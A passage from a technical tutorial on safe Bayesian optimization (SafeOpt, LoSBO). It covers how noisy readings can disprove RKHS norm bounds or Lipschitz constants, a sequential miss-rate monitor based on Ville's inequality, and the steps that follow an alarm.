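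With noise, yᵀK⁻¹y is the smallest value of ‖g‖² + Σ(yᵢ − g(xᵢ))²/λ over all functions g in the RKHS. The true function is one of the candidates, so

yᵀK⁻¹y ≤ ‖f‖² + Σεᵢ²/λ

The readings disprove B only if the left side exceeds B² plus an allowance for the last term. If every error is at most E, the allowance for n readings is nE²/λ. If the noise is Gaussian with variance λ, an allowance of 9.2 for two readings or 50.9 for 30 gives 99% confidence. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the left side for the two readings in the example is 5.1. They no longer disprove B = 2, because the left side would have to exceed 2² + 9.2 = 13.2.

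Two readings can also disprove a Lipschitz constant L. If each reading can be wrong by at most E, then

L ≥ (|yᵢ − yⱼ| − 2E) / d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

*Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (Jin, Khajenejad and Yong, 2020) uses a similar formula for systems that change over time, and adds twice the largest input error to the denominator. These systems also have random disturbances in their motion. The printed formula does not subtract them, so large disturbances could cause it to reject a correct L.

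In the earlier cosine example, LoSBO with L = 0.5 and E = 0.1 certified inputs up to 2.01, where the cosine is −0.43. An accurate reading there, combined with the one at 0.3, shows that L must be at least 0.69, so the test correctly rejects L = 0.5, but only by using data from an unsafe trial.

### Why passing proves so little

The straight line 1 − 0.1x and the score with a cliff at x = 2 agree to eight decimal places at inputs 0, 0.5 and 1, so any check that uses only readings at those inputs gives the same result for both. However, the line stays above the threshold until x = 10, while the score with the cliff drops below it at x = 1.98. Ruling out the cliff from these readings requires an assumption about unvisited inputs.

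The term "validated" obscures this point in set-membership identification, a branch of control theory to which Fiedler and colleagues connect LoSBO's bounds. Methods in this field keep every function consistent with the data and the assumptions. *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) calls the assumptions "validated" if at least one such function exists. *Control of nonlinear systems* (2014) uses the same definition but explains that data can only invalidate assumptions. In the plateau example, a Lipschitz constant of 0.1 is validated in this sense, although the cliff's slope is about 10.

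Bastos and O'Hagan recommend choosing test inputs that cover the whole region where the model will be used. This is straightforward for a computer simulation, but in a safe run that region includes inputs the user is not yet allowed to try.

### Monitoring after every reading

A rule designed for 20 checks is no longer valid if the run continues. Even when 95% intervals have the correct 5% miss rate, the chance of reaching four misses rises from 1.6% after 20 checks to 74% after 100. A monitor can account for repeated checks by using Ville's inequality, which underlies the confidence sets of Neiswanger and Ramdas.

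1. Start with a score of 1.
2. After a miss, multiply the score by 4. After a reading inside its interval, multiply it by 0.842.
3. Raise an alarm if the score ever reaches 20.

Each factor is the probability of the observed result, a miss or a hit, at a 20% miss rate divided by its probability at a 5% miss rate. If the chance of a miss, given everything so far, is at most 5%, the expected factor is at most 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is then at most 5% over a run of any length.

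The alarm sounds if the third miss comes by check 9, the fourth by check 18 or the fifth by check 27. Over 20 checks, false alarms occur in 1.6% of runs, the same as for the fixed rule. The monitor detects a true miss rate of 20% in 53% of runs, compared with 59% for the fixed rule. This is a small loss in detection, and it allows the results to be checked after every reading.

The 5% limit assumes that the function is a draw from the GP. For one fixed function, even the correct kernel can give errors that repeatedly fall on the same side, so an alarm is evidence against the model's probabilities but not necessarily against a norm bound. A user who relies on the norm-based theorem can instead raise an alarm when a single reading lies more than 3.6 noise standard deviations outside the theorem's bounds. With δ = 0.01, the chance that the function ever leaves those bounds is at most 1%. With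 Gaussian noise, the chance that at least one of 30 readings is off by more than 3.6 standard deviations is also about 1%.

Neiswanger and Ramdas's confidence set can serve the same purpose. If no function in the assumed class F remains in the set, then with confidence 1 − δ either F or the noise model is wrong. However, it may be hard to compute whether the set is empty.

### What to do after an alarm

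The algorithm should first stop expanding the safe set. It should also withdraw certificates for inputs it has never tried and discard the old intervals, as it would after a re-fit. It can then return to the initial safe set, or to tried inputs whose readings were well above the threshold. If the machine can't safely keep running there, the user has to shut it down.

Repeating a reading at a known safe input helps find the cause of a mismatch. If repeats scatter more than the noise model allows, the noise variance is too low. If they agree with each other but not with a prediction made before any reading there, the mean, kernel or lengthscale is more likely to be wrong.

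The user can then shorten the lengthscale, raise β or B, or increase L. The values calculated from the data are only minimum corrections. If the readings show that L is at least 0.69, setting L to 0.69 assumes that they include the steepest slope, which is 1 in the cosine example. Conformal methods widen the interval automatically, but also only after an unsafe trial. A user who changes the model because of an alarm needs new evidence to support it, since the readings that prompted the change can't test it independently.

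The safe optimization experiments described earlier counted unsafe trials rather than warnings, so they don't show how often a monitor would raise an alarm in time. A good test would be to run a monitor alongside SafeOpt with β = 2 in Fiedler and colleagues' simulations, and measure what share of the unsafe runs trigger an alarm before the first unsafe trial and how many safe runs are stopped needlessly.
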